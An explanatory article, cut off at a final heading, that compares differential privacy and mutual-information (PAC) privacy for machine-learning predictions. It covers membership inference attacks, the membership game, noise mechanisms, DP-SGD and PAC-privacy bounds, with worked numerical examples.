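# Differential privacy and mutual-information privacy for the predictions of machine-learning models

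## What a model's answers can reveal about its training data

Differential privacy and mutual-information privacy are two families of mathematical guarantees that limit how much a computation reveals about its input data. Both apply to machine learning, where an owner trains a model on records about people and then lets others use the model.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on a table of patient records, one per patient. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a list of symptoms, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as diagnoses. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which input goes to which class, until the model fits the records. The hospital keeps the weights on its own servers and provides an interface through which anyone with access can send an input (the query) and receive an answer (the prediction). Some interfaces return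 a hard label, which is a single class, and others return a soft label, which is a probability for every class. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, point out that credit bureaus already give access to their models only in this way, and that an interface would be enough for most uses in medical diagnosis. The attacker in this setting can send queries and read answers but never sees the weights.

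Any useful model reveals something about people, including those outside its training data. If its answers show that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk, anyone can apply that to a stranger who has the trait, whether or not the stranger's record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) does not count this kind of inference as leakage, since no owner of a useful model can prevent it. It counts only what the model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about others in the same population. Even a person's presence in the data can be sensitive. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

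### Why answers leak

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a measure of error, on the training records. The loss on new records usually falls too, but often by less, so the finished model tends to be more accurate and more confident on the records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues built an attack that uses this difference. They trained "shadow models" on data resembling the target model's. Because they knew which records had gone into each shadow model, they could train a classifier to tell answers about training records from answers about unseen ones. They tested the attack on models built with commercial services, without knowing the algorithms or architectures. On models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

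Withholding the probabilities does not stop membership inference. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) starts with the simplest attack on hard labels, which calls a record a training record whenever the model classifies it correctly. Its accuracy is 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2, so it is right 60% of the time against a model that classifies 100% of its training records and 80% of new records correctly. A stronger attack in the paper submits many altered copies of a record, rotated, shifted or with noise added, and measures how much alteration it takes to change the label. Training records tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so the attacker can use that distance in place of a confidence score. This attack did as well as attacks that use the full probabilities.

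Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting is sufficient for a membership attack but not necessary. A model can therefore leak which records it was trained on even without a gap between training and test accuracy, the usual symptom of overfitting. Their counterexample uses a deliberately altered training algorithm, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models.

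There is reason to expect even honestly trained models to leak information about their training data, because accurate learning can require memorising individual records. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures how far a model has memorised a record as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Real data contain many rare sub-groups, some with a single record in the training set. One record does not give a learning algorithm enough information to distinguish an uncommon sub-group, where fitting the label will improve accuracy on later inputs, from one so rare that it will hardly ever recur. To avoid losing accuracy on the uncommon sub-groups, the algorithm has to memorise records from both kinds. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 samples from a typical long-tailed distribution,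 about 17% of the samples appear only once, and an algorithm that does not fit them loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy.

According to *TRAP* (2026), a fine-tuned language model (one trained further on a smaller dataset) memorises the part of each example that the other examples do not explain. Developers decide when to stop training by watching the validation error, which is the error on held-out data. Common examples dominate that error, so it can keep falling while the model memorises rare ones. A falling validation error is therefore poor evidence of privacy.

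### The membership game

Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers formalise it as a game, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the usual form:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population.
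3. The attacker receives the record, with its true label, and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

The coin sets the attacker's prior, the belief held before seeing any answers, at 50%. Any success rate above 50% must come from the model. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the success rate minus one, so blind guessing scores 0 and always being right scores 1.

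*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) uses a variant of the game in which the owner starts with a fixed pool of records and puts each one into the training set with probability 1/2. The attacker knows the pool, how the owner sampled from it, and everything else except which records the owner used. The prior for each individual is again 50%, but the secret is now the whole subset.

The 50% prior probability of membership is a convention that probably favours the attacker. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, note that a training set is usually a small part of a population, and they use a prior of 10%, which they still consider conservative. They judge the published attacks to be weak threats under that prior when the target model generalises well enough to be deployed.

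An attack's success rate is an average over records, so it can hide differences between them. Carlini and colleagues ran the simplest loss-based attack on an image classifier and got 60% accuracy overall, but among the 1% of records that the attack marked most confidently as members, it was right only 48% of the time. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) describes attackers who choose promising records before sending any query, and warns that a low score over all records may understate the risk to some of them.

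### Releasing weights and releasing predictions

If an owner publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run the model on any input indefinitely and inspect its internals. If the owner only answers queries, each answer reveals little. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) compares the millions of parameters in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the 1,000 classes among which it chooses, and adds that a small change in the training data can move the weights a long way while barely altering the predictions. But the information released accumulates over many answers, and an attacker can use earlier answers to choose each new query. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020) notes that several studies have reconstructed a model's parameters from a series of its predictions.

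Withholding a model's weights appears to make membership inference harder. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued that it does not, because under their assumptions about how trained weights are distributed, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, which an attacker can work out from the model's answers. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed that these assumptions fail for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps computed on random batches of records. They showed that the best attack on models trained this way does need the weights, and they built an attack using the weights that beat earlier ones. Their derivation also relies on idealisations, and they ran the experiments in simple settings, so the size of the effect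 is less well established than its direction.

Privacy loss is also counted differently for the two kinds of release. Private training adds noise while the model is learning, so that the weights themselves are safe to publish. Later answers add no further privacy loss, because nothing computed from the protected weights can reveal more than the weights do. If the owner protects only the answers, each one uses up part of a privacy budget, the total leakage the owner will allow. Van der Maaten therefore has the owner fix the number of queries in advance. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) note in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that one generated passage is hundreds of releases, so the count rises quickly for a model that writes text. A guarantee for answers therefore has to cover the whole exchange. Dwork and Feldman's definition does this for any strategy of choosing queries,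 and *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) likewise requires privacy for the full transcript.

### Two definitions

An attack shows only what one method achieved against one model, but a privacy guarantee has to hold against every method, including those nobody has devised yet. It must therefore be based on a quantity that depends on what is released, not on the attacker's skill.

Differential privacy (DP) supplies one. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, trace it to work by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith in 2006. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and, using some randomness, produces an output. The output could be a set of weights, one label or the transcript of a million answers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

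Pr[M(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set Y of possible outputs. Pr is a probability over M's own randomness; the datasets are fixed. The number e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far one record may shift the probability of any outcome: with ε = 0 and δ = 0 there is no shift at all, and with ε = 1 the probability may grow by a factor of up to 2.718. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance, such as 0.00001, by which the output may exceed that limit.

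The inequality translates into limits on an attacker's mistakes. Write FP for the chance of declaring an absent record present and FN for the chance of declaring a present record absent. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the condition as a pair of constraints:

FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ

Adding the two inequalities gives FP + FN ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). In the game with a fair coin, the attacker errs with probability (FP + FN)/2, so any attacker succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Zhu and colleagues use this upper bound. With δ = 0.00001, it is 73.11% for ε = 1 and 52.50% for ε = 0.1.

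Mutual information starts from the attacker's beliefs. Let S be the secret, for instance the subset of the pool that the owner used for training, and let P be the prior, a probability for each possible value of S. After seeing an output, the attacker revises P by Bayes' rule into a posterior Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P measures the size of the revision:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(s) · ln(Q(s)/P(s))

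The sum runs over all possible secrets s. The divergence is zero when the output leaves the attacker's beliefs unchanged, and large when the attacker becomes confident of something that seemed improbable before. The mutual information I(S; M(S)) is the average of this divergence over all possible outputs of M, weighted by their probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If the secret is one fair coin flip, the mutual information lies between 0 and ln 2 nats (about 0.693 nats, or one bit).

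PAC privacy, the framework of Xiao and Devadas, uses this quantity as a tool. Its definition is a statement that no attacker can reach a given success rate at inferring the secret, and a cap on mutual information is the usual way to make that statement true. (The initials stand for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.)

### One bit, measured both ways

A small example shows both quantities. A fair coin flip decided whether one person, Ada, is in the training set, and her membership is the secret. The owner publishes a single report, "in" or "out", which is true with probability e/(1 + e), about 73.1%. Statisticians call this randomised response.

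The report "in" has probability 0.731 if Ada is in the data and 0.269 if she is not. The ratio of these probabilities is exactly e, and for the report "out" it is 1/e. The release therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and a smaller ε would require a larger δ.

The attacker's best strategy is to believe the report, which gives the right answer 73.1% of the time. This equals the upper bound computed above for ε = 1 and δ = 0, so no other release with those parameters could help a membership attacker more.

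The mutual information is the average divergence between the attacker's beliefs before and after a report. The prior is 50/50 and the posterior after either report is 73.1/26.9, so the divergence is 0.731 · ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 · ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111 nats. Both reports give the same figure, so the mutual information is also 0.111 nats, about 16% of the 0.693 nats the attacker could have learned.

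Changing how often the owner tells the truth moves all of these numbers together, though at different rates:

| ε | Attacker is right | Mutual information (nats) | Share of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0012 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 16% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.328 | 47% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.603 | 87% |

For small ε, the mutual information is close to ε²/8, so reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the information almost ninetyfold.

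Only the mutual-information definition depends on the prior. Suppose the prior chance that Ada is in the data is 10%, the rate Jebreel and colleagues use, and the owner reports exactly as before. The release still has ε = 1, but the mutual information drops to 0.041 nats. An attacker who reads "in" should now put the chance that Ada is in the data at about 23%.

The owner of a real classifier releases only its predictions, but each one may still reveal a little about every person in the training data. The owner has to choose whether to limit the differential-privacy parameter ε or the mutual information over the whole series of predictions.

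## The case for differential privacy

The argument for differential privacy starts from the failure of older methods, most of which depended on a guess about what an attacker would know. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees after removing names, addresses and social security numbers. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, recount how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 on an attack that matched the health data to the Cambridge voter register by sex, zip code and date of birth. Only one voter matched the governor's entry on all three, so she was able to identify his medical history.

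Exact statistics can fail in the same way. In another of their examples, a company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Neither figure alone reveals the new employee's salary, but anyone who saw both can work out that it is 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000.

A data owner cannot foresee every register or earlier announcement that an attacker might hold, so proponents of differential privacy want a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as the data holder's promise that each person "will not be affected, adversely or otherwise" by letting the holder use their data, no matter what other studies or datasets exist.

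### With your record and without it

No useful study could keep that promise if it were taken literally. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer that knows Alice smokes raises her premium. The study has affected her, but the insurer would have raised the premium even if she had refused to take part, because the finding would have been the same. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) makes the point with the first Cancer Prevention Study, which ended in 1972. Its results change what anyone would conclude about a chain smoker born after that year, even though the study cannot have used that person's data.

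Proponents of differential privacy count as a loss of privacy only the difference that a person's own record makes. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) expresses this difference by comparing two sets of beliefs. The attacker starts with any prior over possible datasets. In the actual world, the data owner computes an output from the real data, and the attacker updates the prior to a posterior. In the hypothetical world, the owner first replaces the person's record with a fixed default value, and the attacker, who knows about the replacement, updates the same prior on the same output. Differential privacy keeps the two posteriors close.

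This follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a dataset is the prior, times the probability of the output given that dataset, divided by the overall probability of the output. With δ = 0, replacing Alice's record changes each of the last two quantities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes any posterior probability by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1. The prior is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the result holds for every attacker. Kasiviswanathan and Smith also proved the converse for small ε, that any procedure that keeps the two posteriors close under every prior is differentially private, with a somewhat larger ε.

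Mutual information compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the release, but no informative release can keep that change small for every prior. For example, an insurer that had never suspected a link between smoking and cancer will change its view of Alice a great deal when a release reveals the link, whether or not the data include her record.

The two comparisons agree for an attacker who already knows every record except Alice's. An output computed without her record would tell this attacker nothing new, so it would leave the attacker's beliefs unchanged. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) uses this to show that such an attacker's belief about the missing record changes by at most 2ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event. Differential privacy therefore limits how much the best-informed attacker's beliefs change from before to after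 seeing the output. Larger changes are possible only for attackers who still had something to learn about other people.

The same comparison applies to consequences. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, cites a result by McSherry and Talwar. If each possible output is assigned a non-negative value, one person's participation can change the expected value by a factor of at most e^ε. If Alice would face an expected cost of $1,000 from a study she stays out of, then with ε = 0.1 joining it can raise that cost to at most $1,105. The $1,000 already includes the higher premium for smokers. Differential privacy does not help someone who objects to the finding itself, and Fioretto and colleagues treat that objection as a separate ethical question.

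### A ceiling on membership inference

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) applies the definition to a very well-informed attacker. The owner takes a fixed set of records, adds one of two candidate records chosen by a fair coin flip, and trains a model. The attacker receives the model, the fixed records, both candidates and the training algorithm, and only has to work out which candidate the owner added.

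The ceiling on the success rate derived earlier, 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), holds even for this attacker. Written as a limit on the attacker's advantage, it is

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues prove the same bound for the ordinary membership game, in which the attacker knows the population but not the other training records. It improves on two earlier bounds on the advantage, e^ε − 1 from Yeom and colleagues and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ) from Erlingsson and colleagues. With δ = 0 the three compare as follows:

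| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | no limit | 0.632 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.982 | 0.964 | 98.2% |

Even this attacker does little better than guessing at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 4 the guarantee permits almost any success rate. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the guarantee allows, and Humphries and colleagues report that earlier experiments found large values of ε sufficient against the attacks then known. One group built a tool for choosing ε from the measured success of attacks. An owner who chooses ε this way is assuming that the known attacks are close to the best possible.

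For any prior, not just 50%, no output can multiply the odds that Alice is in the data by more than e^ε, provided that δ = 0 and her membership is independent of the other records. In the earlier example with a 10% prior, 23% is therefore the highest posterior that any release with ε = 1 could produce.

A positive δ weakens this guarantee. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that the attacker's overall accuracy is still limited, but that there may be no limit on how often the attacker is right when declaring a record present. For example, if a procedure publishes one person's record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing, an attacker who declares a record present only when it is published is never wrong. The paper obtains a limit on how often such declarations are right only for attackers who make them often enough.

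Vadhan treats δ as an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as publication of the whole dataset, and says it should be negligible. Kasiviswanathan and Smith find that their guarantee about beliefs remains meaningful when δ is below roughly ε²/n, where n is the number of records. With ε = 0.1 and 50,000 records, this threshold is 0.0000002, one hundredth of 1/n, which Humphries and colleagues give as the usual upper limit. Kifer and colleagues add that people often misinterpret δ. A procedure satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so a single pair describes it poorly.

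The ceiling also depends on how the training records were chosen. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split a dataset so that members resembled one another more than they resembled non-members. Standard attacks could then identify members perfectly, even on models trained with differential privacy. Attacks also improved in more realistic cases, such as when all the members came from one health region and the non-members from others.

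This does not contradict the definition, as Humphries and colleagues say. A model trained on one region's patients learns what those patients have in common, and it would have learned the same thing if any one of them had been left out. As in the smoking example, the model learns a general fact, but here that fact reveals membership. A patient who cares mainly about hiding that they attended a particular clinic should not rely on the figures in the table.

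### Later computation and groups of records

Differential privacy is closed under post-processing, which means it still holds after any later computation that does not go back to the original data. Suppose someone applies a function g to a protected output. The result is in a set Y exactly when the output is in the set of values that g maps into Y, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. If g uses its own randomness, the argument works for each outcome of that randomness and therefore for the average.

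An attack is also a function applied to the output. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how much computing power the attack uses, whether anyone has invented it yet, or whether it combines the output with a dataset that leaks ten years later. Fioretto and colleagues call differential privacy "future-proof" for this reason. Dwork and Roth point out that it also deals with linkage attacks like Sweeney's, because an outside dataset helps an attacker no more against someone in the data than against someone who is not.

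The guarantee also covers groups of people, but it weakens as the group grows. If a procedure is ε-differentially private for one record, it is kε-differentially private for k records. Dwork and colleagues prove this by changing the k records one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.5 for each person, an attacker can correctly tell whether a given individual is in the data at most 62.2% of the time. For a family of eight who are either all in the data or all out of it, the combined ε is 4, and the attacker can succeed up to 98.2% of the time.

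The same arithmetic applies when one person appears in several rows of a table. If a hospital keeps one row per visit and sets ε for each row, its most frequent patients get the least protection. For text, it can be hard to decide what counts as one person's contribution. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, lists this among the reasons differential privacy may not match what people expect when a language model is trained on their words. It also lists the blurred line between public and private text and the importance of the context in which information reappears.

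The phrase "differ in one record" is also ambiguous. Some authors mean that one dataset has an extra record, while others mean that one record has been replaced by another, which amounts to a removal and an addition. A procedure that is ε-differentially private in the first sense is only guaranteed to be 2ε-differentially private in the second, so two owners could quote the same ε for guarantees that differ by a factor of two.

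Group privacy also shows why ε cannot be negligible. Replacing at most n records turns any dataset of n records into any other of the same size. If ε is far below 1/n, then nε is close to zero, so all datasets of that size produce nearly the same outputs, and the release contains almost no information about the data.

### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

Kifer and colleagues describe a survey that counts 52-year-old women. The count is 523 with a respondent called Jessie and 522 without her. The exact count reveals Jessie's age and sex to an attacker who already knows about the other 522 women, but very little to one who knows nothing about the others. Differential privacy avoids having to decide what the attacker knows by making the published count random, so that any given figure is about as likely with Jessie's record as without it.

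The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity S, the largest change in the answer that one record can cause. For a count, S = 1. Dwork and colleagues add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance y from zero is

(1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b), with b = S/ε

Changing one record moves the true answer by at most S, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(S/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires.

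For a count with ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 whether the dataset has 500 people or 5 million, so the relative error is very small in a large dataset. If people randomised their own answers before handing them over, the error in the total would grow with the square root of the number of people. If each person belongs to only one category, publishing the count for every category needs no extra noise per count, because adding a person changes only one count.

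Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is more common in machine learning. Far from the centre, a small shift can change its density by an arbitrarily large factor, so Gaussian noise needs a positive δ. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the standard deviation as S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where the sensitivity S is now measured as a straight-line distance. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 9.7 times the sensitivity.

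Sensitivity is a maximum over all possible datasets, including ones that look nothing like the owner's. Taking this maximum makes the guarantee hold for every dataset, but it can require far more noise than the owner's data would need.

### Training with DP-SGD

The obvious way to protect a trained model is to treat training as one large function, work out its sensitivity and add noise to the finished weights. Van der Maaten describes a method that does this for linear models. It requires a strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point, and a penalty for large weights. The sensitivity is then 2K/(Nλ), where N is the number of records, K limits how steep the loss can be and λ is the strength of the penalty, so a model trained on more data needs less noise.

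Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Their loss is not convex and can have many low points, and changing one record may lead training to a different low point. There is no tight bound on how far this can move the weights. An owner who used a safe but loose bound would have to add so much noise that the model could become useless.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, gets around the problem by limiting the effect of each record at every step. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights so as to lower the loss, from a batch of records at a time. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

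1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than a fixed limit ν to exactly that length, and leave the others alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σν to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.
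6. Record the privacy loss, and repeat until training ends.

Written as a formula, with B for the batch and g_n for the gradient of record n, the update uses

g̃ = (1/|B|) · [ Σ g_n / max(1, ‖g_n‖/ν) + Gaussian noise ]

If ν = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.

Clipping supplies the missing sensitivity bound. No record can add more than ν to the sum, so the owner knows how much noise is enough without knowing anything about the shape of the loss. Clipping most affects records with large gradients, which are often the ones the model fits badly.

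Random batches help as well. If each batch contains 600 of 60,000 records, each record has a 1% chance of being used in a step. An attacker cannot tell which steps used it, so the ε for each step is roughly a hundredth of what it would be if the attacker knew the record was in the batch.

The last part is accounting, which is needed because training takes many steps and each one leaks a little. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total, which grows more slowly than a plain sum over the steps. In practice, owners often choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, then use the accountant to compute the σ they need. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy updates, as though the attacker had watched the training, although the owner normally releases only the final weights or answers computed from them.

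Every prediction made with the finished weights is post-processing, so ε does not grow with the number of queries. The owner does not need to limit queries, track users or worry that they will pool their answers.

This holds only if nothing else uses the private records. Later training the model further on the same data weakens the privacy guarantee, as does trying several values of ν and keeping the one that works best on private data. Van der Maaten chose ν this way and, for simplicity, left the resulting leakage out of the analysis, so the privacy guarantees in those experiments are somewhat weaker than reported.

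### Who relies on it now

The US Census Bureau was the first to use differential privacy on a large scale, in a tool called OnTheMap that shows where people live and work. It later used the method for the 2020 Census. Kifer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bureau, note that the redistricting data it published in August 2021 were the first such files with a formal privacy guarantee. Fioretto and colleagues name Apple, Meta, Google and LinkedIn among the companies that have adopted differential privacy.

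Many of these uses involve statistics rather than trained models. Google has used differential privacy to collect data on Chrome usage, and Microsoft has done the same for Windows. Language models are a newer use. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses differential privacy to train the models that suggest the next word.

Official guidance now concentrates on whether claims of differential privacy are sound. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the technology relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. In March 2025 NIST published its final advice on assessing such promises, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The document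 arranges what a buyer should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems.

Even code that follows the textbook exactly can contain such a mistake. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a standard program for generating Laplace noise can produce some values but not others. According to Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, these gaps can break the guarantee within a few queries. An owner who quotes a value of ε therefore needs to show that the software achieves it. The owner also needs to state the value of δ and whether the guarantee covers a person or only a single row.

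## The case for bounding mutual information

Xiao and Devadas call differential privacy the most successful and practical privacy definition of the past two decades. They proposed PAC privacy because they think differential privacy does not settle a data owner's main question. A hospital that answers queries, for example, wants to know how likely it is that someone can use the answers to infer facts about its patients. The hospital cannot determine this from the parameter ε alone, because how much of the data an attacker can recover also depends on what the attacker already knew. An attacker who already has the whole dataset can reproduce it whatever the owner does.

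This objection matters less for membership inference, where ε converts directly into an upper limit on the attacker's success rate, than for other attacks. *A new way to look at data privacy* (Zewe, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of faces. Differential privacy concerns whether an attacker can tell that someone's photograph was in the data, but the owner might care more about whether an attacker can extract a silhouette that a friend would recognise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy can also yield limits on reconstruction, but PAC privacy starts from the success rate of whichever attack the owner has in mind.

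Real data are also uncertain to most attackers. Suppose an owner collects n values, each drawn independently from the same bell curve, and publishes their exact average. An attacker who otherwise knows only the curve cannot recover the values, because many datasets share that average. Differential privacy does not account for the attacker's uncertainty. Two datasets with different averages always produce different outputs, so the release has no finite ε. The release is nearly harmless when measured by mutual information, even without added noise. A formula in Xiao and Devadas's paper implies that the average reveals ½ ln(n/(n − 1)) nats about any one value, which is about 0.0005 nats when n is 1,000.

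Devadas told Zewe that PAC privacy "exploits the uncertainty or entropy of the sensitive data" and in many cases needs "an order of magnitude less noise". The argument holds only if the uncertainty is real. In the salary example, someone who knew the total of the other 25 salaries could calculate the last one from the new average. An owner who cannot rely on natural uncertainty can create some by training on a secret random half of the pool.

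The other complaint is the amount of noise. Suppose a release is a vector of d numbers with length at most r. Xiao and Devadas prove that if Gaussian noise is to keep the mutual information below a small budget v for every algorithm and every distribution of the data, the noise's average length must be of order r · √(d/v). The noise has to cover all d directions because the output might vary along any of them. For a small neural network with 24,790 weights, √d is about 157, so the noise would be far larger than the weights themselves.

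Differential privacy lessens this problem by hiding one record at a time. If a single record can change the output by only about 1/n, noise of order √d/n is enough, which can be small for a large dataset. Xiao and Devadas accept this but object that the owner must first prove a limit on how much one record can change the output. Computing this sensitivity exactly is intractable in general, not only for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues extend the objection to predictions. Even if predictions usually change little, an owner who needs a worst-case bound cannot benefit from this without proving that they always change little.

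### A definition in terms of success rates

PAC privacy describes a game between the owner and an attacker. The owner first fixes a criterion ρ, which equals 1 when the attacker's guess is close enough to the secret to count as a breach, and 0 otherwise.

1. The owner draws a secret S from a known distribution P_S and releases M(S), the output of a procedure M.
2. The attacker knows P_S and M and has unlimited computing power, but has not seen S. After seeing the release, the attacker makes a guess Ŝ.
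3. The attacker wins if ρ(Ŝ, S) = 1.

The procedure is (δ, ρ, P_S)-PAC private if no attacker wins with probability greater than 1 − δ. Unlike in differential privacy, δ here is the attacker's guaranteed failure rate, so the owner wants it to be large.

The criterion can describe almost any attack. For numerical data, the owner might count a guess as a breach if it comes within a certain distance of the truth. For a training set of n people, a breach might mean naming nearly all of them. For membership inference, the attacker succeeds by correctly saying whether a given record is in S. Xiao and Devadas warn that the criterion must be chosen carefully. Distance works for ages or incomes, but two images can be far apart numerically and still show the same recognisable person.

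The success probability averages over all the randomness in the game, including the draw of the secret, whereas differential privacy keeps the datasets fixed. An attacker who knows less than P_S and M can do no better than one who knows both, so the guarantee also covers less-informed attackers, although it does not measure how much their ignorance lowers their chance of success.

### From information to success rates

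A success rate means little without a baseline, since anyone can guess a fair coin flip half the time. Let q be the best success rate an attacker can reach before seeing the release, and p the rate after seeing it. The central result of PAC privacy is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I(S; M(S))

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. If the mutual information is small, p has to be close to q.

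Xiao and Devadas prove it by comparing the real situation with a sham one. In the real one, the attacker receives M(S). In the sham one, the owner draws a second, unrelated secret S′ from the same distribution and sends M(S′) instead, without telling the attacker. The attacker uses the same strategy both times, and the owner always checks the guess against S.

1. Consider the pair made up of the secret S and the release the attacker received. The divergence between the distribution of this pair in the real situation and its distribution in the sham one is exactly I(S; M(S)). This is an equivalent way to define mutual information.
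2. The pair, together with the attacker's own random choices, determines whether the attacker wins. A referee who hears only "won" or "lost" has less evidence about which situation is the real one than a referee who sees the whole pair. The divergence between the two winning rates is therefore at most I(S; M(S)). Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.
3. In the sham situation the attacker is guessing blind and wins at some rate q′, which cannot exceed q.
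4. If p is above q, replacing q′ by q brings the comparison rate closer to p and can only reduce the divergence. This gives the stated inequality.

Nothing in these steps depends on ρ. An owner who keeps the mutual information below a budget B therefore limits every attack at once, and needs only the prior success rate q to turn the budget into a percentage. At a prior of 50%, Zhu and colleagues obtain these limits for a single release:

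| Budget in nats | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| 2^−2 (0.25) | 83.78% |
| 2^−4 (0.0625) | 67.5% |
| 2^−8 (0.0039) | 54.4% |
| 2^−10 (0.00098) | 52.21% |
| 2^−32 (0.00000000023) | 50.001% |

At this prior the bound cannot be improved. Ada's randomised report carried 0.111 nats and let the attacker be right 73.1% of the time, which is exactly the maximum the inequality allows for 0.111 nats. For a small budget B, this maximum exceeds 50% by about √(B/2), so cutting the excess tenfold requires cutting the budget a hundredfold. A fair coin flip contains 0.693 nats of information, so a budget of that size or larger does not limit how accurately an attacker can infer the outcome.

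When an attack is harder, the attacker's prior chance of success is lower, and the same limit on mutual information allows a lower success rate. Xiao and Devadas consider a dataset in which each person has one of 100 equally likely values, so a blind guess about one person is right 1% of the time. If the release carries 1 nat in total, the inequality bounds the attacker's success rate at 36%. If the algorithm also treats all records alike, the bound tightens to 17% for a dataset of 10 people and 6% for 50, because the same nat is spread over more people.

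Groups are easier to handle for a similar reason. A mutual-information budget covers the whole secret from the start, so unlike ε, it does not grow with group size. Zhu and colleagues add that the limit is tighter for a group than for an individual because the attacker's prior is lower. This is true, but partly because the attacker has to be right about every member of the group to win.

### Choosing the noise by simulation

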